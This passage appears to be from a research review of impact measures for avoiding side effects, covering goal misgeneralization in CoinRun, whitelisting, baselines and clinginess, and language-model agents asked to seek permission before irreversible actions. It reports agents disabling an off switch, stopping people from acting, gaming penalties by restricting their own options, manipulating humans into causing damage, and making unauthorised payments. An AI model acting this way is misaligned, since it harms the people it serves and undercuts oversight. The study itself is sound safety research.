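The success rate alone can hide the failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the randomly placed coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Tests for side effects have the same weakness, because a robot that ignores vases will leave most of them unbroken in a roomy house.

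More varied training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. If an agent that always runs right misses about 45% of such coins, as the 2023 baseline did, it loses only about 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points per level out of a possible 10, so a loss of less than 1% was enough to change the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variety. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the region where cheese could appear was quite large.

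This helps a designer who knows what to vary. Adding a few training houses with vases on the floor would probably fix the robot that avoids tables. But the designer has to think of adding them, and impact measures are supposed to prevent harms that nobody thought of.

### Can a penalty contain a goal that went wrong?

Some researchers hope that an impact measure would limit the damage when an agent learns the wrong goal. An agent that had wrongly learned to run to the right-hand wall would still run there, but with a penalty on large changes it wouldn't demolish a house on the way. Designers would not have to predict which wrong goal the agent might learn. This protection would be valuable because, as Langosco and colleagues explain, an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas one whose skills fail in a new place can only cause accidents.

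An agent's caution may fail to carry over to new situations because the agent learns it in the same training as its goal. At each step the learning algorithm receives a single number, the reward minus the penalty, and nothing in that number makes caution generalise better than the goal. An agent trained to collect coins can learn to run to the right instead, if that is where the coins were during training. Similarly, an agent penalised for breaking vases can learn to avoid the tables they stood on.

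Designers could avoid this problem by applying the formula whenever the agent acts, not only during training. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum gave the example of a spacecraft that must not land on an astronaut in a blue spacesuit. The designer writes code that subtracts 10 points whenever there is a blue pixel under the craft. If nothing in training is blue, a system that learns only from its rewards never learns this rule. But a system could avoid landing on even the first astronaut it encounters by predicting what the screen would look like after each possible action, running the code on the prediction, and shutting down if the result is negative.

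This works if the formula's inputs are reliable, and a blue pixel is easy to detect. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) need estimates of what the agent could do next, which a neural network has to learn in any large environment.

CoinRun offers some evidence on how such estimates fail. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent's *critic*, the part that estimated how much reward was still to come, on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without the coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. If a designer used this critic in an AUP penalty to protect the agent's ability to get coins, an action that destroyed the coin would incur almost no penalty, because it would hardly change the estimate.

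The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor and critic had trained together on the same reward and learned different wrong goals. This is mildly encouraging for a designer who wants to use one network to check another, since a check that fails differently from the policy might catch some of its mistakes. Such a check wouldn't have helped with the coin, because both the actor and the critic ignored it.

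### Which generalisation is the right one?

In 2020 Matthew Barnett argued that no training method could solve *inner alignment* without information about what people care about. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its designers trained it on, rather than another that happened to fit. The problem looks purely technical, because a method that worked for every reward function would work equally well for an alien civilisation with different values.

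Barnett's argument against this view has four steps:

1. During training, the agent finds out how good the outcome is in a finite number of situations.
2. In use it will meet other situations. If it didn't, training would amount to letting it loose in the real world.
3. Many reward functions agree about every training situation and disagree about the others, so the agent has to extrapolate in some way.
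4. People accept some of these extrapolations and not others, and the difference depends on their preferences, which the training data leave out.

One example is a lunar lander trained on landing pads that are all painted red and surrounded by flags. Its training fits two rules equally well, which are to land where the ground is red and to land where there are flags. On the real Moon, the lander may veer off towards a distant crater that someone has painted red. People would identify a landing pad by its flags, because this fits their idea of what a landing pad is for.

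Telling the agent to choose the simplest rule that fits could easily still lead it to "land on red", because which rule is simplest depends on the language the rules are written in. In a similar experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape.

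For an impact measure, the choice is between rules such as "spare fragile things" and "avoid tables". Barnett's argument shows that the training data alone can't settle this choice, but not that settling it takes much information. In CoinRun, 2% of the levels were nearly enough. Someone had to choose those levels knowing that the coin mattered, but they didn't have to describe human values in general.

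Turner made a similar point in reply. He thought people should be more careful about claiming that a problem requires information about values. Building an AI that only does small things shouldn't require fully specifying what people want, even though it can seem to require a list of everything bad.

He also suggested, with low confidence, that designers may have to choose two of three features: large effects, no given *ontology* (the categories in which an agent describes the world), and few assumptions about values. AUP gives up large effects, but it might let an agent do small, useful things without anyone specifying categories or preferences. An agent given good categories might have large beneficial effects and still avoid catastrophes, without needing to know much about preferences. Barnett found this interesting but said he would be surprised if it were true.

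Turner mentioned the idea without yet arguing for it. One difficulty is that a designer who supplies the categories has already made some decisions about values, for example by including vases in the description of a room and leaving out dust.

### A list of permitted changes

In June 2018, a few months before he published AUP, Turner proposed *whitelisting*, an impact measure that relies on given categories. He described it in *Worrying about the Vase*, which he posted as TurnTrout. The designer shows the agent examples of acceptable changes, perhaps on video, and the agent receives a penalty for every other kind of change.

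The agent divides what it sees into objects and assigns each one a probability of belonging to each category. Suppose it gives an object a probability of 0.8 of being a vase, 0.1 of being a heap of shards and 0.1 of being something else. After the agent bumps into the table, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so 0.7 has moved from "vase" to "shards". If the examples never showed a vase becoming shards, the agent's penalty is proportional to 0.7. Permission to glue shards into a vase doesn't include permission to break a vase into shards.

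A small set of examples of permitted changes can guard against many side effects. Leaving something off this list makes the agent miss an opportunity, whereas leaving something off a list of forbidden changes may lead it to cause harm. The cleaning robot would only need to recognise that one object had turned into another kind of object and that nobody had shown it this change, even if it had never seen a sculpture break. If one missing entry blocked many good plans, the agent could also ask for permission to add it.

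Turner tested whitelisting in 100 random gridworlds of up to 5 by 5 squares. He simulated an imperfect recogniser that gave an object's true category a probability of about 0.8. An ordinary Q-learning agent broke more than 80 objects. With moderate noise in the recogniser, the whitelisting agent finished every level without breaking any, though with more noise it left up to 10 levels unfinished. The results show that the method can cope with new layouts, but not how it copes with new kinds of object, because Turner supplied the categories himself.

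For unfamiliar objects he suggested replacing named categories with a learned *latent space*, in which a neural network represents each object as a point and similar objects should lie close together. If an object moves from point $z_1$ to point $z_2$, its penalty depends on the distance to the nearest permitted change:

$$\min_{(z_{\text{start}},\, z_{\text{end}})\,\in\,\text{whitelist}} \Big[\, d(z_1, z_{\text{start}}) + d(z_2, z_{\text{end}}) \,\Big]$$

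Suppose the examples include someone emptying a glass of water. If a full vase lies 0.2 from the full glass and an empty vase lies 0.3 from the empty glass, emptying the vase scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If a heap of shards lies 4 from the empty glass, smashing the vase scores 4.2. The agent can therefore infer from the glass example that it may empty a vase but not smash it. But the network computes these distances, so the method works in an unfamiliar house only to the extent that the network measures similarity accurately there.

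Whitelisting also misses harm that doesn't change what kind of object something is. Turner's example is running a powerful magnet over a hard drive, which destroys the data, but the object is still a hard drive. Similarly, if a robot classes a sculpture made of broken glass as shards from the start, smashing it further doesn't change its class. Some things, such as a field or the sky, don't divide neatly into objects. Because the method discounts small shifts in probability as noise, an agent could also escape the penalty by making a change slowly.

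A commenter thought that whitelisting might help with housecleaning robots but would probably stop working somewhere between them and superintelligence, and worried that a large literature on how to avoid breaking vases could give people a false sense of security. Turner himself was sceptical that the method would keep working as agents became more capable, partly because such agents may revise their categories. Suppose the whitelist doesn't allow turning a floor into tiles. If the agent comes to see the floor as a collection of tiles, it can remove them one by one without turning a floor into anything.

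### When one concept becomes several

Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of change *model splintering*. An agent replaces a coarse model of the world with a finer one, and a single concept in the old model corresponds to several in the new one. One of his examples is honour, which people at various times have treated as a single clear idea covering personal integrity, reputation and the privileges of birth. Someone who must protect a family's honour knows what to do while these coincide, but has to decide which one they meant by honour if an honest member of the family has a terrible reputation.

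In Armstrong's *model splintering formalism*, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. For the cleaning robot, one feature might be whether a vase is intact. In the training houses, the vases that look unbroken are also the ones that hold water, and the robot's probabilities reflect this. If the new house has a vase with a hairline crack, the feature "intact" splits into two features, looking unbroken and holding water. An auxiliary goal of keeping vases intact then has two meanings, and the owner may care about only one.

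Splintering can happen even when the agent's surroundings stay the same, because it is a change in the agent's own model, sometimes caused by learning more. A classifier, by contrast, may meet unfamiliar data while still using the same features. An impact measure that protected the floor of one house for years could therefore stop doing so once the robot understands floors better. An agent that noticed a concept had split could stop and ask which meaning matters, but the answer would be another piece of information about human preferences.

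The 2023 follow-up to CoinRun tried to handle ambiguous concepts automatically, using a method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). The ACE agent kept learning in the levels with randomly placed coins, but without reward information. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of a level, the ACE agent went back for the coin. This suggests that unlabelled experience can help an agent notice that two concepts no longer coincide. However, the agent had to get that experience in the new levels, where its mistakes did no harm.

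### The first day in a new place

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that protection against side effects has to work from a system's first action in the real world, but relative reachability, AUP and the future-tasks method all need a warm-up period to learn the values in their formulas. A robot in a real house can break things while it is still learning. No development environment can fully prepare a system for its first use, because none contains everything in the real world. Even a simple task can do great harm, as when a robot fetching coffee tramples a child in its way.

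The formulas imply that, without a warm-up, neither penalty would at first distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Krakovna and colleagues' agent starts by assuming that no state leads to any other, so after its first move it counts only the state it left as no longer reachable. With 1,000 states, the relative reachability penalty is 1/1,000, whether the agent has broken a vase or stepped to the left. An AUP agent whose estimates all start at zero would estimate the same value for every action as for doing nothing, so its penalty would be 0. Turner and colleagues' SafeLife agents went through a long warm-up before they trained on the task.

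Estimates learned during a warm-up in a simulator or laboratory may not fit the real world, while a warm-up in the real world leaves nothing to prevent side effects until it is over. Schimpf and Fluri argue that having an earlier version of the system do the learning would not solve this, because a version with the same range of actions would have had the same problem when it started, and one with fewer actions would not have learned what the extra actions can do.

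They ran no experiments. How much the objection matters depends on the agent. A supervised household robot might break a few cups in its first week, which most owners would accept, but nobody could accept similar mistakes from a system that runs an electricity grid. Methods that rely less on learned values have an advantage early on. Whitelisting could work from the first minute if the robot already recognises objects, and a robot that infers preferences from the state of a room can begin before it touches anything if it knows how the room works.

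### Language models trained to be careful

The experiments described so far used small networks playing simple games. By 2026, researchers were testing trained caution in language models that send emails and run commands. The penalties in these tests came from rules about particular actions, not from relative reachability or AUP. The tests are therefore evidence about whether caution carries over, but they provide little evidence about whether a general formula would identify the right harms.

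In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) gave a language model its usual reward for finishing a task and added a penalty whenever a program detected that the model had broken a rule. The rules included reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. The model also got a small bonus for doing what a rule required, and it saw a few demonstrations early in training. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that make phone calls for people, so the company has an interest in the result.

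The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four attempts all fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing. If two of them also break a rule and lose 0.5 points each, the average is −0.25, and the model learns to prefer the two failures that broke no rule. A penalty can therefore teach the model caution before it has learned to do the task.

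On simple system-administration and customer-service tasks, models trained only on success broke rules in nearly every episode. With the penalty, violations fell to almost none and the models still did the tasks. Li and Shi also tested TerminalBench, where a model types real commands into a computer. Over five training runs, harmful actions such as deleting files fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66. The model also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop was not due to inactivity. But it succeeded at only about a tenth of the tasks with either kind of training, so it is unclear from this experiment whether a competent agent would stay as careful.

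When they removed the reward for success in a theorem-proving test and left only a penalty for errors, the model stopped solving anything in all three runs. They call this the *inaction trap*, and an impact measure causes it when λ is too high. In an airline customer-service test, general rules about the order of actions led to the same trap. Rules taken from the airline's own policy avoided it, but the model still did no better than one trained on success alone, because no rule could specify which of the permitted changes the customer wanted.

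They also replaced the program that detected violations with the language model's own judgement. In one customer-service test, the model caught every violation, and only about 6% of the actions it flagged weren't violations. But penalties based on its judgement barely helped in training. Violations stayed at 0.94 per episode, compared with 0.38 with the program, and the model completed no tasks. The comparison is rough because the program's results varied a lot across three runs, but it supports the worry that a penalty based on learned concepts may fail in training even when the concepts look accurate.

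Li and Shi tested their models on new examples of familiar kinds of task. Kovalenko and Redchych went further by testing theirs on a different job. They trained small language models as office assistants with 18 tools, such as ones for creating events and sending email. Each tool was labelled with its effect, and the model had to ask before doing anything irreversible. They judged whether an action was reversible by its consequences. Sending an email counts as irreversible because people will have read it, even though the only change to the sender's mailbox is an added message.

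Before training, the main model, which has 4 billion parameters, made 94 irreversible calls without permission in 498 office tasks. After training on good examples, it made none. The improvement carried over when the researchers added distracting tools and eight new kinds of office task, where the model averaged 0.15 violations per task before training and 0.003 after.

The researchers then put the agent in an online shop with 17 tools that it had never seen. The same rule applied, and the irreversible actions were paying, cancelling and refunding.

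| Training | Irreversible calls without permission, in 547 shop tasks | Shop tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 74% |
| Good examples | 24 | 83% |
| The same, then more good examples | 24 | 84% |
| The same, then unlikelihood training on bad actions | 16 | 63% |
| The same, then negative preference optimisation | 16 | 71% |
| The same, then direct preference optimisation | 5 | 67% |

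After training, the model was better at the job but less careful. When a customer wanted to buy something, the original model usually asked before paying, but the models trained on good examples paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks. If the customer then objected to the wording of the answer, these models paid again. Training on office tools seems to have tied the habit of asking to those tools and weakened it elsewhere.

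The last three rows come from methods that use bad actions as well as good ones. The first two make a bad action less likely, and direct preference optimisation teaches the model to prefer a good action to a bad one. All three reduced unauthorised calls in the shop, but the model also completed fewer tasks. Not all the reductions were dependable. In a repeat run of negative preference optimisation with a different random seed, the model made 53 unauthorised calls instead of 16.

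They suspected that the model was relying on tool names because it never saw the effect labels. So they wrote the labels into the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unauthorised calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. In another version, they taught the model to decline requests that none of its tools could serve. It got better at this, but unauthorised calls rose to 64.

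Three other models showed the same pattern, with unauthorised calls rising from 1, 2 and 2 before training to 45, 6 and 39 after it. This is weaker evidence, because those models had completed at most 14% of the shop tasks before training and so had fewer chances to do harm. All the models were small, and larger ones may generalise better. The simulated customer also approved every proposal it recognised.

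The shop experiment separates the cleaning robot's two failures unusually well. The effect labels marked payments and refunds correctly in the new setting, because the researchers had written them for the shop's tools too. But the model's habit of acting on the rule did not carry over. A program outside the model could have read the same labels and blocked every payment the customer had not approved. That would protect customers whatever the model had learned, but only from actions that somebody had labelled as irreversible.

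## Why would an agent that avoids side effects stop other people from acting?

Even if the cleaning robot's caution carried over to every new house, it could still get in people's way, because a penalty on change can give it a reason to stop them from changing things. Researchers call this *clinginess*, and Krakovna calls it *interference*.

Suppose the robot with four equally weighted auxiliary goals has a penalty that compares the room with how it was when the robot arrived, and one of the goals involves a sandwich someone is about to eat. Once the sandwich is gone, the robot's ability to achieve that goal has fallen from 1 to 0, so the average change is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.25λ. The penalty is the same whether the robot throws the sandwich away or the person eats it, because the formula doesn't depend on who caused the change. The robot can therefore avoid the penalty by putting the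 sandwich out of the person's reach.

If taking the sandwich adds two steps to a four-step trip, the robot loses 0.125 points, the same as it loses by going round the vase. It therefore takes the sandwich whenever λ is above 0.5, the same threshold above which it avoids breaking the vase. Raising λ to make the robot more careful also strengthens its incentive to save the sandwich.

Whitelisting has the same flaw, because it penalizes the agent for any unlisted change it sees, no matter who makes it. The agent might therefore seal everything fragile in protective storage before starting work.

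### Sushi on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to test for clinginess. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Stepping into the sushi's square knocks the dish off the belt, but the agent can reach the goal just as quickly without doing so. An agent without a penalty has no reason to prefer either route, and in the experiments it left the sushi alone most of the time.

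Agents with relative reachability or the attainable-utility measure took the sushi away when the penalty compared the world with its starting state. Agents with the reversibility penalty did not, even when it made the same comparison. Krakovna explained on AXRP that an agent in this gridworld can never restore the starting state, because even if it saves the sushi, it cannot return both the dish and itself to their original places. The reversibility penalty is therefore always at its maximum and has no effect on which route the agent chooses. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of these experiments, describes the penalty as passing the test "arguably, for the wrong reason". In a world where the agent could restore the starting state by stopping the person, we should expect this penalty to make it interfere too.

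Krakovna had the sushi example for some time before she and her colleagues published a definition of interference incentives in 2020. Under that definition, an impact term gives the agent an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, the agent can score more by doing something else than by following the default course of action, such as doing nothing.

"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" illustrates this with a world of two states, which we can think of as lunch uneaten and lunch eaten. By default the first leads to the second, and this can't be reversed. The basic future-tasks bonus depends on how quickly the agent could reach each state. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and both states are equally likely as later goals, the average value is (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95, while the lunch is uneaten and (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5, afterwards. An agent with no task would therefore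 never let anyone eat the lunch.

Adding a reference agent that does nothing reverses this. An agent that guards the lunch gets no bonus for the uneaten state and is one step away from the eaten one, so the average value is (0 + 0.9)/2, or 0.45. Letting the person eat gives 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues prove that doing nothing is always best for such an agent when it has no task and the world contains no chance events. In their sushi experiments, agents with the basic bonus interfered, but those with the reference version did not.

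Chance events make the comparison harder. In Krakovna's example, a person has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the person was going to come, the agent should leave the sushi for them, and if not, destroying it would be a side effect. Comparing the outcome to an average of the two cases is wrong in both. In a simulator, designers can replay the same random numbers to find out what would have happened, but they can't do this in the real world.

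### Three baselines

The sushi agents interfered because of their baseline. Researchers have mainly considered three:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Inaction from the beginning* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- *Stepwise inaction* is the world as it would be if the agent had done everything the same up to its latest action and then done nothing.

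Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. For the starting state, the assumption is that people have already arranged things as they like them. With this baseline, even a clock's moving hands count as a disturbance. For inaction from the beginning, the assumption is that events already under way will produce a good arrangement. For stepwise inaction, it is that people and other processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does.

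| Baseline | Interference | Offsetting | Delayed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes: the agent takes away someone's lunch | None in the vase tests, but possible elsewhere | Counted when they happen |
| Inaction from the beginning | No | Yes: the agent rescues a vase and then lets it break | Counted when they happen |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No, even where people would want it | Missed unless the agent predicts them: it drops a vase from a tower |

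Both inaction baselines keep the agent from interfering with the lunch, because the person would have eaten it anyway. They also don't count bad things that would have happened anyway as part of the agent's impact. A commenter on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) asked whether an impact measure should distinguish good defaults from bad ones, such as someone's death. Krakovna, who wrote the post as Vika, replied that if nobody had deployed the agent and someone died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. Specifying what *should* happen usually requires human input about the particular environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

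#### The rescued vase

*Offsetting* means undoing the results of the task, or compensating for them, to bring the world back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as it stays intact. The agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its 50 points.

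Relative reachability counts only losses, but it still penalises a rescue because the agent can no longer reach a state with a broken vase as quickly. In the baseline world the vase is already broken, so the reachability of that state is 1. If the agent would need three steps to break the rescued vase and the discount factor for reachability is 0.99, the reachability falls to about 0.97. This loss is tiny, but the agent has already collected its reward and has nothing to gain by leaving the vase alone.

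With a discount factor of 1, there is no loss, because the agent could still break the vase eventually. This version of relative reachability passed the test, but it ignores any damage that someone could repair. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent puts the vase back even without discounting, because an intact vase gives it options that the baseline lacks.

Stepwise inaction removes the agent's reason to put the vase back. Once the vase is off the belt, it will stay intact if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving it there.

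#### The falling vase

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on the latest step, so a simple stepwise penalty doesn't count the breakage. With either of the other baselines, the agent gets a penalty when the vase breaks, because the vase is intact in the baseline.

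The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what will happen if the agent does nothing from then on, which Turner and colleagues used in their off-switch test. The agent makes one prediction from the state after it lets go of the vase and another from the state it would be in if it had held on. Only the first ends with a broken vase, so the agent incurs the penalty when it lets go. Turner and colleagues' agents compared the predictions only at the ninth step of the round, so they would have missed a vase that landed on the twelfth. Krakovna and colleagues' formula adds up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones.

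Rollouts can produce the wrong penalty for actions that make sense only as part of a series. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout simulates the agent doing nothing after the jump, so the agent is penalized for a fall even if it was going to land safely. They suggest predicting what the agent would really do next.

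### What the gridworld tests found

Turner and colleagues ran their own tests in 2019. In the interference test, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent can block it while heading to a goal. In the offsetting test, the agent earns 1 point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Any agent that blocked the pallet or put the vase back on the belt lost 2 points from a hidden score.

| Test | Starting state | Inaction from the beginning | Stepwise inaction |
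|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (Krakovna and colleagues) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Pallet (Turner and colleagues) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Rescued vase (Krakovna and colleagues) | Passes | Mostly fails | Passes |
| Rescued vase (Turner and colleagues) | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The first and third rows cover relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure, and the others cover attainable utility preservation (AUP). The two exceptions behind "mostly fails" are the undiscounted version of relative reachability and an attainable-utility measure, both counting only losses. The second avoided offsetting some of the time, probably because the agent hadn't finished learning. Turner and colleagues also tested relative reachability with inaction from the beginning as the baseline, and it failed their vase test too.

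Krakovna and colleagues again tried eight penalty weights and kept the best, but with the wrong baseline none of them gave good behaviour, so the failures probably weren't due to a poor choice of weight. The penalties seem to have caused the problem, because agents without a penalty passed both of Turner and colleagues' tests and did well on Krakovna and colleagues' vase test.

The two teams wrote their code separately and got similar results, which makes a programming error less likely. But their results differed in the off-switch test with the starting-state baseline, where Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone and Turner and colleagues' agents disabled it.

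The starting-state baseline's two passes are weak evidence of how it handles offsetting in general, because the vase was intact at the start and rescuing it kept it that way. Turner and colleagues don't want a factory robot to build a car and immediately take it apart. The starting state contains no car, so that baseline would give the robot a reason to take the car apart once it had collected its reward.

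### The open door

In 2019, stepwise inaction with rollouts looked like the best choice, and Krakovna concluded that it was clearly better than inaction from the beginning. By 2020 she had changed her mind because she realised that people sometimes want an agent to undo what it has done.

In her main example, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. We would like the agent to close the door behind it.

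We can calculate the AUP penalties with the same four auxiliary goals, one of which needs the vase:

| | Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Inaction from the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the door open | 0.25λ for opening it | 0.25λ once the vase breaks |
| Agent closes the door | 0.25λ for opening it and 0.25λ for closing it | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whatever it does next. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so saving the vase counts as a further change, which AUP also penalises. Relative reachability doesn't penalise saving the vase, but it gives the agent no reason to close the door either. A baseline of inaction from the beginning compares the outcome with a house whose door never opened, so the agent closes the door.

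Krakovna, posting as Vika, adds an example in which the same flaw kills a pedestrian. An agent has to drive along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead, and once it accelerates, the car keeps moving at a constant speed. The stepwise penalty applies when the agent accelerates, because the rollout ends in a collision. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to brake and may be penalized for braking. A baseline of inaction from the beginning compares the outcome with one in which the car never moved, so it gives the agent a reason to stop.

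Stuart Armstrong thought this example also showed that an agent needs to understand what changes mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should distinguish the two, and that hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon. She still accepted that impact measures probably need some information about what changes mean.

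### Which effects belong to the task?

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting. The choice of baseline alone can't separate them, because the stepwise baseline discourages both and the baseline of inaction from the beginning encourages both. Krakovna distinguishes them by whether the effect being undone is part of the task's purpose. The agent should close the door because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should leave the vase intact because that was the purpose of the rescue.

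She proposed using inaction from the beginning and putting this information into the task reward. If the agent earns 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact, and the penalty for an intact vase is a few hundredths of a point per step, it has no reason to break the vase. Her gridworld had given a single reward for the rescue. In the first version, the agent kept putting the vase back and rescuing it again to collect more points. She then changed the layout so that the agent could never catch up with the vase. By 2021 she thought the test mainly showed that the reward was badly designed.

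Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans raise three objections to relying on the reward to stop an agent from undoing its work. A reward large enough to do this may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping that work in place. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns points at various times during the task. And an agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

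Krakovna also suggested a hybrid that restarts the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the baseline includes the intact vase, but the open door still counts against the agent until it reaches the shop. This works only if the agent earns rewards for completing tasks and not for partial progress. If it earned a point for getting through the door, the baseline would restart with the door open.

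For tasks with a definite goal, Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. It couldn't break the vase after rescuing it, because the intact vase is a consequence of the rescue, but it could close the door, because the open door isn't a consequence of arriving at the shop.

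An example from Filan shows why this may not be enough. An agent builds a nuclear power plant, which supplies electricity and causes pollution. Both are consequences of having a working plant, so a rule that protects all such consequences would also protect the pollution. The agent needs to know why people wanted the plant before it can tell that it should clean up the pollution and leave the electricity alone.

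Filan also asked about an AI that cures cancer. People who would have died live on, and if the baseline is inaction from the beginning, everything they then do departs from it. The AI therefore has a reason to stop its patients from acting. This clinginess arises again because the baseline excuses only what people would have done without the agent, whereas other penalties excuse human actions more broadly. It would be very hard to list every good consequence of a cure in a reward function. Krakovna agreed, said that the measure might need information about human preferences, and called the choice of baseline an open problem.

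### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the stepwise baseline is a crash at every moment. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled anyway. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction from the beginning has the same problem if the agent takes over a moving car.

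A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but a designer would need a different default for each job. Turner suggested training a simpler agent to behave normally and using its behaviour as the baseline. The penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also needs a baseline action, so somebody still has to find one that is safe to fall back on.

### Plans that change over time

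In a comment on Krakovna's post, Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty also makes an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. An agent normally has no reason to do this, because its later self has the same goals.

Suppose an AUP agent's only auxiliary goal is to press a red button, worth 1 point, and that γ is 0.9. The agent starts eight steps from the button. Its route to its real goal takes it within two steps of the button and then back to eight steps away, twelve steps in all. As it approaches, its attainable utility for the button rises from 0.9⁸ (about 0.43) to 0.9² (0.81). It falls by the same amount as the agent walks away. If we add up the changes without discounting them, the total penalty is about 0.76λ.

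If the agent locks its own arm for 20 steps before setting out, it can't press the button until the lock opens. Its attainable utility drops at once to 0.9 to the twentieth power, or 0.12, which incurs a penalty of about 0.31λ. Walking then adds no penalty, because the agent could get back to the button from anywhere on its route by the time the lock opens. The lock therefore cuts the total penalty by more than half.

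The agent never intended to press the button, so the lock changes only what the agent *could* do, which is what AUP measures. The other two baselines have a similar weakness. Under both, the penalty compares the agent's current ability to press the button with its ability from where it started, so an agent about to walk past the button would reduce its penalty by first making sure that it couldn't press the button any sooner than it could from the start.

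## Does excusing human actions reward manipulation?

An agent becomes clingy because its penalty depends on what changed, not on who changed it. The natural remedy is to penalize the agent only for its own effects. Turner tried this in 2018, soon after he proposed whitelisting. He found a rule that doesn't penalize the agent for people's actions, but saw that the agent could then escape the penalty by getting a person to do the damage.

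### Which effects belong to the machine?

Turner imagines a human H and a machine M acting in the same world with policies $\pi_H$ and $\pi_M$. $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ is the set of immediate and delayed side effects that follow if both carry out their policies. A minus sign between two sets removes from the first everything that is also in the second. Turner works out M's share of the effects in three settings, each more realistic than the last.

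In the simplest setting, H and M each make one choice, such as which button to press, and then stop. M answers for whatever would not have happened if it had done nothing (∅):

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H, \varnothing)$$

Suppose H presses a button that smashes a lamp, and M can press one that smashes a vase. Both break if M presses its button, and only the lamp breaks if it doesn't. M is therefore responsible only for the vase.

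In the second setting they press buttons for many turns, and the buttons always do the same things. H can now react to M. If she smashes the lamp only because M's first move annoyed her, the formula above blames M for the lamp, since the lamp survives in the world where M does nothing. Turner wanted to respect H's right to change her mind. In both worlds he therefore has her behave as if she had watched M carry out its plan:

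$$\text{effects}(\pi_{H|M}, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_{H|M}, \varnothing)$$

She now smashes the lamp in both worlds, so it drops out of M's share.

This fails in general because one action can make another possible. Suppose M pushes a vase to the left, within H's reach, and H decides to break it. In the world where M does nothing, H acts as if M had moved the vase, but the vase is still out of reach and survives, so M gets the blame for H's decision.

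Turner's solution goes through M's plan one step at a time. We can write the comparison as

$$\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\text{effects}\big(\pi_{H|t-1},\, \pi_M^{:t}\big) - \text{effects}\big(\pi_{H|t-1},\, \pi_M^{:t-1}\big)\Big]$$

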